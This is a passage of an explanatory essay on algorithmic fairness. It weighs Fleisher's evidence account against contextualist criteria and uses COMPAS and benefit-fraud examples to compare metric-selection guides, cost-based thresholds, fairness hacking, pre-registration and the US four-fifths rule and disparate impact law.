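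Hellman compares each group's ratio of false positives to false negatives, rather than comparing false positive rates directly. The ratio is supposed to show how a system weighs the two mistakes. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and it would be wrong to apply his rule only to white defendants. On ProPublica's original figures, COMPAS's false positive rate was 1.6 times its false negative rate for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and about half of it for white defendants (23% to 48%).

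Hellman points out that the ratio also depends on who is in each group, so a difference that looks like a double standard may not be one. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, the ratio would change even though the courts applied the same standard of proof. She therefore treats a difference in the ratio as "suggestive of unfairness", not as unfairness itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King reached a similar position in 2025. They argue that fairness means caring equally about each group, and they treat differences in this ratio as rebuttable evidence that someone doesn't.

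Hellman's best point is that a large difference in errors matters even when base rates fully explain it. The difference shows how much harm will follow if the recorded base rates are wrong, so it is a reason to spend money on checking them. It is also a reason to ask whether the model compounds an earlier injustice. Suppose victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against a prisoner may predict accurately, but it adds to the harm he suffered as a child.

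Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose testing whether evidence about people would still be informative if the background injustice had never happened. A camera recording of a crime in progress passes this test, but the output of a policing algorithm that relies on historical crime data fails it, and they consider it more troubling to punish people based on that output. Calibration can't settle whether a score passes, since the score may be calibrated because it captures the effects of injustice.

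Separating belief from action also repairs Fleisher's argument about detention. If keeping an unfair detention tool is four times as bad as dropping a fair one, a court should drop the tool once the chance that it is unfair exceeds 20%. A 53% chance is more than enough. The flag was nearly worthless as evidence, so the case for dropping the tool rests on earlier doubts about it and on how much worse it is to keep an unfair tool. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the court would need a chance above 50%.

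### Passing the test without fixing the problem

If a criterion is only evidence of fairness, making a model pass doesn't necessarily make it fairer. Fleisher uses the philosopher David Lewis's phrase *news management* for the mistake of changing the evidence instead of the problem it points to. Someone who buries his head in the sand makes this mistake, because he changes what he learns about an approaching danger but not the danger itself.

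COMPAS could be made to pass a test of equal false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores. On ProPublica's original counts, this would mean flagging about 318 more white defendants who did not reoffend. The 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged would still have medium or high scores. Philosophers use the term *levelling down* for producing equality by making some people worse off while helping nobody in the group that had the complaint.

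Passing a fairness metric loses most of its value as evidence once a developer has trained the model to pass. If 90% of fair models and 20% of unfair models would pass a test they weren't trained to pass, then a pass lowers a model's chance of being unfair from 50% to 18%. But if developers adjust every model until it passes, fair and unfair models all pass, and the chance stays at 50%. Fleisher cites research on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent words. Gonen and Goldberg found in 2019 that methods for removing gender bias could make an embedding look unbiased while the bias remained.

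Some repairs are genuine. Fleisher thinks that forcing a score to be calibrated can help when bad training data caused the bias and the main harm is a new one created by the algorithm. For example, replacing the health-cost algorithm's label, which had caused the gap in patients' health, closed most of that gap. But Elzayn and Goldin showed that an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged may only exchange one violation for another. An auditor who hears that a developer has closed a gap should ask what the developer changed and whether a measure nobody optimized has also improved.

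### Could the right criterion depend on the context?

The main rival to the evidence account is *contextualism*, which holds that fairness does require particular criteria, but different ones in different settings. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, offer a worked-out version. They ask the evaluator to specify three things:

- **J**, whatever justifies giving people different outcomes, such as need or effort.
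- **U**, the benefit or harm that people receive.
- **G**, membership of a socially important group that does not itself justify different outcomes, such as race or sex.

A procedure gives people fair equality of chances if those with an equal claim can expect the same benefit on average, whatever their group:

E(U | J = j, G = g) = E(U | J = j, G = g′), for every j and every pair of groups g and g′

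This is only one requirement of fairness, and it doesn't demand that every deserving person get the benefit. An imperfect procedure will treat some of them worse through bad luck. The procedure is unfair if the bad luck falls more heavily on one of these groups.

Their main example is a city that gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. Need alone justifies the payment, so J is the true outcome, which is whether the child would leave without the cash. The cash is the benefit, so U is the decision whether to give it. The formula then becomes equalized odds, which requires Black and white children to be equally likely to get the money, both among those who would leave and among those who would stay.

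They acknowledge that the result has an awkward consequence. Suppose 40 of 100 Black children and 20 of 100 white children would leave, and a model allocates money to 80% of those who would leave and 20% of those who would stay.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Get the money | 44 | 32 |
| Would have left, among those who get it | 32 of 44 (73%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Would have left, among those who don't | 8 of 56 (14%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

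Black children are more likely than White children to need the money, both among those who receive it and among those who miss out. Loi and colleagues accept this because every criterion has some counterintuitive result.

Swapping J and U gives the stricter form of predictive parity. Suppose a company tells amateur drivers whether it is safe for them to race a Formula 1 car, and only those told to go ahead have a claim to survive the race. The recommendation then justifies different outcomes, and survival is the benefit. Fairness requires that men and women who received the same recommendation be equally likely to survive. Loi and colleagues admit that they picked this moral theory to make the example work. They suggest that insurance and film recommendations may be more realistic cases, and they accept that in many settings neither criterion will follow.

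Fleisher makes two main objections to contextualism. One is that it multiplies kinds of fairness merely to rescue the metrics, though he grants that this version largely escapes the objection because it rests on a single principle. The other is that we can keep the context fixed and still find counterexamples. Suppose the school program also aims to redress historical wrongs and gives extra help to Black students. It would fail equalized odds, yet Fleisher considers it fair. (He describes the false positives as students who get the money and still drop out. For a model that predicts dropping out, they are students who get it but would have stayed anyway. The example works with that correction.)

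Contextualists can rightly reply that the school has changed what justifies a payment, which is one of the three things their theory requires us to settle first. The division between contexts therefore follows from their theory, although Fleisher thinks that dividing contexts so finely is ad hoc. The drawback is that if race becomes part of J, no Black child and white child have the same J, so the formula no longer compares them and sets no limit on how far the school may favor one group.

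Another of Fleisher's counterexamples, giving the money to every student, fails because it satisfies equalized odds. Everyone who would leave and everyone who would stay gets the money, whatever their race. Loi and colleagues can also answer the coin example, since their principle covers only socially important groups, and being in room A doesn't affect anyone's place in society.

The evidence account still has an advantage when the data are poor. Loi and colleagues concede that we may never have a true outcome that meets their conditions in practice. A city, for example, can't directly observe who would have left school without the money. If its records are only a rough guide to this, equalized odds on them can't be a strict requirement, but failing it may still be evidence that children with equal needs have unequal chances. The two views can therefore be combined, with fair equality of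 chances describing a fair program and the metrics providing evidence of whether the city has one.

### Does a predictable gap still count?

Fleisher also considers a *contributory view*, on which failing a relevant criterion makes a system less fair, though other considerations can outweigh that failure. He thinks this view would be essentially identical to the evidence account if, as some philosophers hold, a reason to do something is evidence that one ought to do it. He prefers the evidence account because the same statistics can result from discrimination, negligence or an innocent process. The wrong lies in how the disparity came about and in the failure to respect people equally, and the statistics are only evidence of it.

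The views differ over a gap that everyone expected, such as the one in the benefit example. On the evidence account, calculating that gap gives the auditor no further reason to think the model unfair. The gap may still be a reason against using the model on the contributory view, because predicting it doesn't make an investigation any less unpleasant for the person going through it.

Fleisher is right that a gap isn't automatically unfair, as the free counseling vouchers showed. But the benefit model's false positives were 140 people with valid claims who went through needless investigations, and those investigations were harms in their own right. Explaining the gap doesn't make them any less harmful, though good reasons for using the model might outweigh the harm. An auditor can therefore stop treating a predictable gap as evidence that the model is unfair and still count the investigations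 among its harms.

### Where do the likelihoods come from?

The evidence account requires knowing how often fair and unfair models would produce a given result, but nobody has a set of models known to be fair or unfair from which to count. Fleisher leaves the estimate to the background knowledge of developers, experts and the people affected, who may well disagree. If Narayanan is right that a model's statistics have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, any result may be about as likely from a fair model as from an unfair one, which would put every likelihood ratio close to 1.

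Experiments can supply some of the numbers if the hypothesis is a particular fault rather than unfairness in general. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) names random sampling, historical prejudice in the training data, and how the algorithm works as three possible sources of a disparity. Researchers can create each one artificially and see how the metrics respond. When Hinnefeld and colleagues did this with label bias, most of their metrics hardly changed if base rates already differed, so the likelihood ratio of most metrics was close to 1 for that fault in those data. Yet *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), which defends a causal criterion instead, grants that group differences in error rates "often signal an underlying bias". Both can be true, because "often" doesn't specify how frequently the same differences appear without bias.

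No experiment can show which models should be called fair. Suppose two auditors study the same detention score, and both start with a 50% chance that it is unfair. They agree that 80% of unfair scores would have a false positive gap. The first auditor thinks fairness means applying the same risk threshold to everybody. Given the different base rates, she expects 70% of fair scores to have a gap too, so after finding one she puts the chance that this score is unfair at 53%. The second thinks innocent people of every race should face the same risk of jail. He expects a gap in only 10% of fair scores, so he puts the chance at 89%. They agree about the data and the base rates, but their moral disagreement about what counts as fair leads them to use different likelihoods.

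So the evidence account does need a theory of fairness, or at least a partial one. Fleisher doesn't deny this, and he counts it as a strength that the account works with several theories, including one on which a practice is fair only if nobody could reasonably reject the principle that allows it. In *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, Stewart (2024) instead judges statistical criteria by the ideals of fairness they commit us to. The auditors could use that approach to argue openly about their ideals, instead of leaving them implicit in a choice between 0.7 and 0.1.

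Two auditors can often agree on which result to trust even if they hold different theories of fairness. Both should discount a gap that comes from a tiny sample and doubt a pass that relies on biased records. They could also agree about the health-cost algorithm, which gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients. Few theories of fairness would justify that as a way to find the people with the greatest health needs.

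## How should the deciding criterion be chosen, and by whom?

People who disagree about what makes a model fair may still have to agree on how to test it, because an agency can't wait for philosophers to settle the theory. Several guides break the choice into questions to make it easier.

### Two guides to choosing a criterion

Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, present the Fairness Compass, a decision tree they developed at the insurer AXA. They discuss its questions in this order:

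1. Does a law or policy, such as a quota, aim to raise the share of a disadvantaged group? If so, the criterion should compare selection rates, and the user decides whether groups should get equal numbers or equal proportions.
2. Do base rates differ, and should the criterion reflect that? If they are equal, or the user blames the difference on faulty data or past injustice, the criterion should again compare selection rates.
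3. Are there reliable records of the true outcome? If not, selection rates are the safer comparison.
4. Does some other trait legitimately explain part of the difference, as working hours might explain a difference in pay?
5. Do the labels come from human judgments that may be biased?
6. Does fairness depend more on precision (the share of flags that are correct) or on recall (the true positive rate)?
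7. Does the model produce a score or a yes-or-no answer?
8. Which type of error matters more?

Ruf and Detyniecki's general rule is that precision matters more when a flag harms the person flagged, and recall matters more when the model helps people. For a model that picks insurance claims for fraud investigation, this leads to predictive parity if no quota applies, fraud really is more common in one group, and investigations reliably find the truth. In their example of a bank that approves loans, it leads to equal opportunity for creditworthy applicants.

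The other guide comes with a University of Chicago toolkit introduced in *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018). According to *Fairness Decision Tree*, the toolkit's web version includes a "fairness tree" for choosing a metric. Saleiro and colleagues separate metrics based only on who gets selected from metrics based on errors. If selection punishes people, an auditor concerned with errors should look at the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong), the false positive rate, or both. If selection helps people, the auditor should look at the false omission rate (the share of unflagged people who are true cases), the false negative rate, or both.

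The table applies both guides to the counts from the benefit example. The first three rows cover the model as a fraud detector, and the last three cover a hypothetical program with the same counts that offers help to the people it flags.

| System | Guide | Metric | Group A | Group B | Verdict at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive | Fairness Compass | Share of flags that are correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | Pass |
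| Punitive | Aequitas | False discovery rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | Pass |
| Punitive | Aequitas | False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 | Fail |
| Assistive | Fairness Compass | True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | Pass |
| Assistive | Aequitas | False omission rate | 0.20 | 0.05 | Fail |
| Assistive | Aequitas | False negative rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | Pass |

For both systems, Aequitas offers one metric that passes and one that fails, and leaves the choice to the user. The Compass recommends a single metric, but the reasoning for the fraud case is weak. Ruf and Detyniecki want to limit the number of people wrongly suspected. But equal precision can hide that a model wrongly flags innocent people far more often in one group, as it does here. Someone with the same concern could just as well have chosen the false positive rate.

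The earlier questions can matter even more. Ruf and Detyniecki illustrate their metrics with 63 invented insurance claims, in which a third of men's claims and a third of women's are fraudulent. Because the base rates are equal, the second question in the tree, read literally, leads to demographic parity. The model passes that test if the cut-off for the difference in flag rates is 0.1, since it flags 31% of men's claims and 38% of women's. But it wrongly flags 6 of 28 legitimate claims from men (21%) and 6 of 14 from women (43%). Of the claims it flags, 7 of 13 from men and 2 of 8 from women are fraudulent. The model would therefore fail on precision, but a user who followed the tree would never reach the question about precision.

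On the third question, Ruf and Detyniecki mention reoffending as an outcome without readily available true records, because a new offense lies in the future and the police may never detect it. They advise comparing selection rates in such cases. Following this advice would settle the COMPAS dispute with a metric that neither side mainly relied on, and COMPAS would fail it by 24 percentage points.

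Answering the base-rate question requires both data and a view about society. Ruf and Detyniecki describe two worldviews from earlier research, "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal". Choosing between them is easy for breast cancer, since 99% of cases occur in women, but for arrest records the choice is one of the main points of disagreement. The guide therefore moves the disagreement to an earlier step without resolving it. This is still useful because the user has to write down an answer that others can challenge. Ruf and Detyniecki say that other people could reach a different result for the same system, and that they want to support the decision rather than impose one.

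It can also be hard to say whether a system is punitive or assistive. Saleiro and colleagues class housing inspections as punitive when they lead to fines and repair costs. A landlord would agree, but a tenant without heating would see the inspection as help. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which also uses a fairness tree, has developers first work out which groups the system could harm and how. For inspections, developers would then at least identify both landlords and tenants.

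Aequitas also lets users choose the reference group. It divides each group's rate by the reference group's rate and, under the 80% rule, accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.25. The reference can be the largest group, the group with the lowest rate or a historically favored group. Suppose three groups have false positive rates of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. The model passes if the second group is the reference, because the other groups' ratios are 0.83 and 1.17, but it fails if the first group is the reference, because the third group's ratio is then 1.40.

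### What the costs of mistakes can settle

Reducing false positives and spreading them equally between groups are different aims, and the harm a mistake causes matters mainly for the first. Common advice overlooks this difference by recommending a false positive metric if false positives are worse than false negatives. Saleiro and colleagues give a version of this advice when they say that harmful interventions call for minimizing false positives.

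Suppose a person has a risk r of being a true case. Flagging them is a mistake with probability 1 − r, so its expected cost is (1 − r) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false flag. Leaving them alone has an expected cost of r × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper option when

r × c_FN > (1 − r) × c_FP, or equivalently r > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false flag is four times as harmful as a miss, the model should flag people whose risk exceeds 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

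Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, use a more general version that includes the benefits of correct decisions. If b_TP is the benefit of a correct flag and b_TN the benefit of correctly leaving someone alone, then

threshold = (c_FP + b_TN) / (c_FP + c_FN + b_TP + b_TN)

Suppose a miss does 1 unit of harm, a false flag does 4, and catching an invalid claim brings 3 units of benefit. The threshold is then 4/8, or 0.5. So even the threshold depends on the benefit of catching an invalid claim as well as the relative harm of the two mistakes.

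Judging how bad a false flag is relative to a miss determines the decision threshold, but not what the groups are owed. In the benefit example, everyone scores 0.8, 0.2 or 0.04, so every threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 flags the same people. (The false omission rate of 0.05 in group B is an average over its unflagged people, of whom 50 score 0.2 and 750 score 0.04.) One official might think a false flag is three times as bad as a miss, which gives a threshold of 0.75. Another might think it is half as bad, which gives 0.33. Both would flag the same 700 people and find that false positive rates differ by 0.15 while predictive parity holds. Resolving their disagreement wouldn't change either result or tell them which should take priority.

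Weighting false flags heavily enough does close the gap between the two false positive rates. If a false flag counts nine times as much as a miss, the threshold is 0.9 and the model flags nobody. Both rates are then zero, but the model is no longer useful to the agency.

When false flags do great harm, it matters more who suffers them, so a gap in false positive rates deserves more attention if an investigation stops someone's payments for months than if it takes one phone call. But the false positive rate and the false discovery rate both count the same wrong flags, so an estimate of c_FP can't determine which of the two to compare. Someone who thinks innocent people should face the same risk of being flagged in every group has a reason to compare false positive rates, while someone who thinks a flag should be equally reliable in every group has a reason to compare false discovery rates.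 Choosing between these views requires a principle about what people are owed, such as fair equality of chances.

A difference in harm can justify treating groups differently. Suppose a stopped payment hurts people in group A more because they have less in savings, so that a false flag does 4 units of harm in A and 2 in B. The cost rule then gives thresholds of 0.80 for A and 0.67 for B, though the law may not allow thresholds that depend on the group. Because these thresholds are based on the size of the harm, they make the false positive rates equal only by coincidence.

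### Comparing the consequences directly

If error rates matter because of their effects on people, one could compare those effects directly. Gupta and colleagues propose doing this with three measures: the decision-maker's utility, such as a bank's profit; the average utility of the people in each group; and a "social planner's" judgment of how utility is spread between groups. An egalitarian planner tries to minimize the difference between groups, while a Rawlsian planner, named after the philosopher John Rawls, tries to make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

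The benefit example shows what this adds. Suppose each needless investigation costs a claimant 4 units and nothing else affects claimants' utility.

| Average harm among | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| People with valid claims | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| People flagged | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Gupta and colleagues average over everyone in the group, as in the first row. The other two rows differ in the same way as false positive rates and predictive parity, so anyone measuring harm still has to choose a denominator.

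It does help in judging repairs. The agency could equalize error rates by investigating 120 more people with valid claims in group B. Average harm in B would then rise from 0.16 to 0.64. The difference between the groups would still be 0.24, but B would now be the worse-off group. A Rawlsian planner would also reject the change, because the worst-off group's harm would rise from 0.40 to 0.64. A repair that satisfies equalized odds can therefore fail both tests.

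Gupta and colleagues recommend looking at which trade-offs are possible before choosing a policy. They calculate the *Pareto front*, the set of policies for which any gain on one measure requires a loss on the other. On a standard dataset of German loan applicants, a Rawlsian planner could do well while the bank kept about 98% of its maximum utility. Eliminating the difference between groups, as an egalitarian planner would want, left the bank with less than 75%. Policies chosen for the best trade-off between accuracy and equal opportunity often did poorly when the researchers compared their effects on utility.

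The paper also tests policies that decide cases near the threshold partly by lottery. Across five datasets, lotteries often improved the trade-off for an egalitarian planner but made little difference for a Rawlsian one. The paper reports gains in fairness on every dataset, but its table shows a gain of zero for the hospital data when one rule applied to everyone.

The weak point is the choice of utilities. Gupta and colleagues set them by assumption and accept that people may contest them. A bank can estimate the cost of a default, but the harm a wrongful refusal does to an applicant is much harder to quantify. If the bank alone picks that number, it determines the answer almost as directly as if it picked the metric.

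Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, let several parties weight eight fairness metrics, then train a model for both accuracy and the weighted total. All eight metrics are ratios, where 1 means parity and 0.8 corresponds to the 80% rule. In their case studies, one party wants similar predictions for people with similar records or needs, comparing only true cases. The other wants equal average predictions across groups. The table shows the results for models trained on the COMPAS data and on an American survey of medical care, with the weight for the similar-people metric listed first.

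| Data | Weights | Similar people | Groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| COMPAS | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |
| Medical care | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7% |
| Medical care | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1% |
| Medical care | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4% |

With equal weights, the medical model passes both metrics at a threshold of 0.8, so both parties could reasonably accept it. None of the three COMPAS compromise models passes the similar-people metric, although a model trained for that metric alone reached 0.83. Equal weights therefore don't guarantee a model that both sides can accept.

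The COMPAS figures also look unreliable. Northpointe's score was right about 65% of the time, so a model that is right 96% of the time has probably used information that gives away the outcome. No stakeholders took part in the study. Rahman and colleagues inferred the preferences of public safety advocates, civil rights organizations and others from published work, and they call these preferences hypothetical.

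### What people choose when someone asks them

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) showed 18 people with no training in AI a model that rates loan applicants' credit as good or bad. Participants first described fairness in their own words, then worked with software and a researcher to turn their ideas into criteria that could be calculated. They each wrote between one and five criteria, for a total of 47.

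| Type of criterion | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| One existing outcome metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing outcome metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about what information the model uses | 18 | 12 |

So 32 of the 47 criteria were something other than a single standard metric, even though the researchers had explained eight standard metrics beforehand. (The software also had tools for building the other types, which may have encouraged people to try them.)

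Thirteen of the 15 criteria in the first row concerned traits other than protected ones such as age or gender. One participant wanted creditworthy unskilled workers to have the same chance of a good rating as creditworthy people in other jobs. An audit that compared only sexes and races would not test for this.

The largest category has no counterpart among metrics calculated from outcomes. Ten of its 18 rules banned certain information, such as gender, foreign worker status or whether the applicant has a telephone. A ban may not change the results. City of Amsterdam gives the example of an invented school that removes nationality from its admissions model, which still rejects foreign applicants because zip codes reveal much the same thing. But someone can object to a bank using irrelevant facts about them even if the decision is the same, and a fairness metric can't address that objection.

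Participants also disagreed about what to do when criteria conflict. Of the 13 who set priorities, eight required a certain number of criteria to pass, including two who required all of them. The other five cared only about their top-ranked criteria. The study shows that a menu of standard metrics can leave out much of what people care about. It can't show what the public wants, because it had few participants, recruited them through one university and covered one type of decision.

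In companies, the choice often gets little attention. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 software practitioners about projects in 23 countries. The interviewees recognized that fairness matters, but teams frequently ranked it below model performance, deadlines and missing features. They also described unclear definitions, limited support for metrics and patchy documentation. If nobody states a criterion, a developer short of time may well use whatever the toolkit calculates first, making a moral choice for the organization without anyone noticing.

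No single party is equipped to choose well alone. Claimants know what a needless investigation does to them, but usually not how base rates limit the options. Developers know the data, but they have a deadline and often an interest in the model passing. It makes most sense for the body accountable for the decisions, such as the benefit agency's leadership, to choose the criterion after hearing from both and to publish its reasons. Letting the developer or vendor choose alone is the worst arrangement, because they can try several metrics before anyone else sees a result.

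### Why the choice has to come first

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to exploit the freedom to choose which metrics and traits to test. In *intra-metric* fairness hacking, someone keeps one metric and tries different traits, such as race, age or marital status, to find the result they want. In *inter-metric* fairness hacking, they keep one trait and try different metrics. Either method can make a fair model look biased or a biased one look fair.

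They first showed this with invented data on 100 people, each with 1,000 yes-or-no traits assigned at random. The simulated model was right 75% of the time and had no bias built in, yet chance alone produced large gaps for some traits and none for others. In another simulation, they made the model's accuracy differ by 70 percentage points between two groups. Several metrics detected the bias, but average odds difference and demographic parity did not, so a developer who wanted the model to pass could have truthfully reported either of those two.

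Meding and Hagendorff then trained a model on the same American survey of medical care to predict how much care people use. For race, four of 12 metrics indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. For widowed people, two metrics pointed one way and ten the other. Because these counts include small gaps that could be due to chance, they don't measure how biased the model is, but they do show how much choice a dishonest analyst has.

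For searches through traits, the standard protection is to correct for multiple testing. The survey has 134 yes-or-no traits, and the table shows how allowing for all of them affects the results for race, in percentage points:

| Metric | Gap | 95% interval, one test | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
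| Demographic parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

With one test, all three intervals exclude zero. After the correction, only the interval for demographic parity does. (The paper's text says the error rate remains significant, but its table shows otherwise.)

The correction is right for someone who really searched through 134 traits. But a company could abuse it by adding dozens of irrelevant traits to its audit until a real racial gap stopped being significant. If the auditor had planned just these three tests, the error rate gap would also have stayed significant, with an interval of about −10.9 to −1.9. The right interval therefore depends on what the auditor set out to test, and outsiders can check that only if the auditor wrote it down beforehand.

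No such correction exists for searches through metrics, since each metric may correctly measure something different. Meding and Hagendorff call Northpointe's defense of COMPAS arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but add that they can't say either side did it on purpose. When someone chooses a criterion after seeing the results, an honest argument for predictive parity looks the same as an excuse for a failed test.

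They suggest several remedies:

- **Plan the analysis.** Auditors should choose the traits and justify the metric before they analyze the data, and label anything they add later as exploratory.
- **Register the plan.** In *pre-registration*, researchers file their methods with a neutral party before collecting data. An agency could do the same with a regulator, naming the groups, the main metric, its cut-off, the decision threshold and the sample size.
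- **Report uncertainty and size.** A gap should come with an interval, and it should be large enough to matter in practice.

They are less sure about reporting every metric. Doing so could overwhelm readers with contradictory results, some from metrics that nobody has a reason to use, but it also exposes hidden moral assumptions and makes it harder to leave out a failure. They require anyone who reports all the metrics to explain why they dismissed some of the results. A sensible compromise would be to name the deciding metric in advance and report the others in an appendix, so that readers can see what the choice left out.

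An agency can choose its criterion before the audit and still follow Gupta and colleagues' advice to look at the trade-offs first, if it uses different data for each step. Gupta and colleagues selected their policies on training data and then evaluated them on separate test data. The agency could likewise study the trade-offs on one set of records, fix its criterion, and run the audit on records nobody has examined.

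Pre-registration has a gap that Meding and Hagendorff don't discuss. Base rates make some failures predictable, so a department that knows them can often guess which metrics its model will pass. It could register predictive parity in advance and follow the plan exactly, yet still have chosen that criterion because it expected the model to pass. The registered plan should therefore include the reason for the choice, stated generally enough to apply to the department's other models. If the department says it chose predictive parity because investigators need equally reliable flags, it should have to use the same criterion for its next fraud model, even if that model fails the test.

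## Which disparities does the law count?

An organisation can choose its deciding metric in advance, give good reasons for it and still find that the law prioritises another. American employment law starts with selection rates, regardless of error rates. European law does not specify a metric, so the choice is more open to dispute.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars American employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines contain the four-fifths (80%) rule, from which fairness toolkits borrowed their cut-off for ratios. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The agencies generally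 treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, their term for a selection process that works against a group.

Lippert-Rasmussen's imaginary hiring committee judged 90% of qualified and 90% of unqualified applicants correctly, whatever their sex. If the employer hired everyone the committee judged qualified, it would hire 194 of 500 men (38.8%) and 66 of 500 women (13.2%). The impact ratio is 0.132/0.388, or 0.34, far below 0.8. The committee satisfies equalized odds exactly, but the impact ratio doesn't account for error rates.

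Falling below 0.8 doesn't make an employer guilty of discrimination. In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies called the rule a rule of thumb and denied that it was a legal definition. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, criticize computer scientists for using it as a measure of legal compliance. They call it a crude test that often picks out the wrong practices for scrutiny and misses others. Two invented employers show both faults:

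| Employer | Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 of 200 (30%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 0.70 | −1 to 19 points |
| Large | 6,000 of 20,000 (30%) | 2,500 of 10,000 (25%) | 0.83 | 4 to 6 points |

The small employer fails, although its gap could be due to chance and three more women would have raised its ratio to 0.8. The large employer passes, although its gap is certainly real and amounts to 500 jobs. The Guidelines let the agencies disregard a low ratio based on small numbers, and act on a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

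### What the employer and the applicant argue about next

The Supreme Court created *disparate impact* liability, which doesn't depend on proof of intent, in Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971. The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants and employees disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, sets out how a case now proceeds:

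1. The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A low ratio alone does not satisfy the first step. In Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the other staff were white. The Supreme Court held that they had to identify the specific practice responsible for the disparity.

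Women rejected by the hiring committee could challenge its experience requirement, and the employer might answer that experienced people do the job better. Suppose the women then present a practical skills test that costs no more, picks equally good workers and would select 150 men and 125 women, an impact ratio of 0.83. An employer who refuses to switch to that test can lose the case, even though the committee's error rates were equal for men and women.

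In the dispute over COMPAS, one side cited error rates and the other cited predictive values, but under Title VII an employer can't answer a gap in selection rates by citing a different fairness metric that the model passes. The employer has to justify the practice, which is then compared with the alternatives. A model that satisfies predictive parity could still fail at this third step if a less harmful model would have worked as well.

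Other metrics can matter at the second step. Under the Guidelines' technical standards, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower and the difference in scores isn't reflected in job performance. Flores and colleagues cleared COMPAS by a similar standard. In an employment case, though, finding that the difference is reflected in job performance would help to justify the disparity but wouldn't eliminate it.

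The law also limits how an employer can close a gap. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoff scores, because of race or sex. So an employer generally can't equalize selection rates by giving men and women different thresholds on a hiring test. Discarding the results is risky too. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, because the department lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate impact case.

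### Federal policy in late 2026

The federal government has largely turned against disparate impact liability, but Congress hasn't repealed it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing it a lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the opinion would help carry out the order.

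The office mainly argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it, as New Haven did. It therefore reads the three steps much more narrowly. A practice would count as a business necessity if it were "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumed job-related. The person suing would have to prove both that the practice caused the gap and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well.

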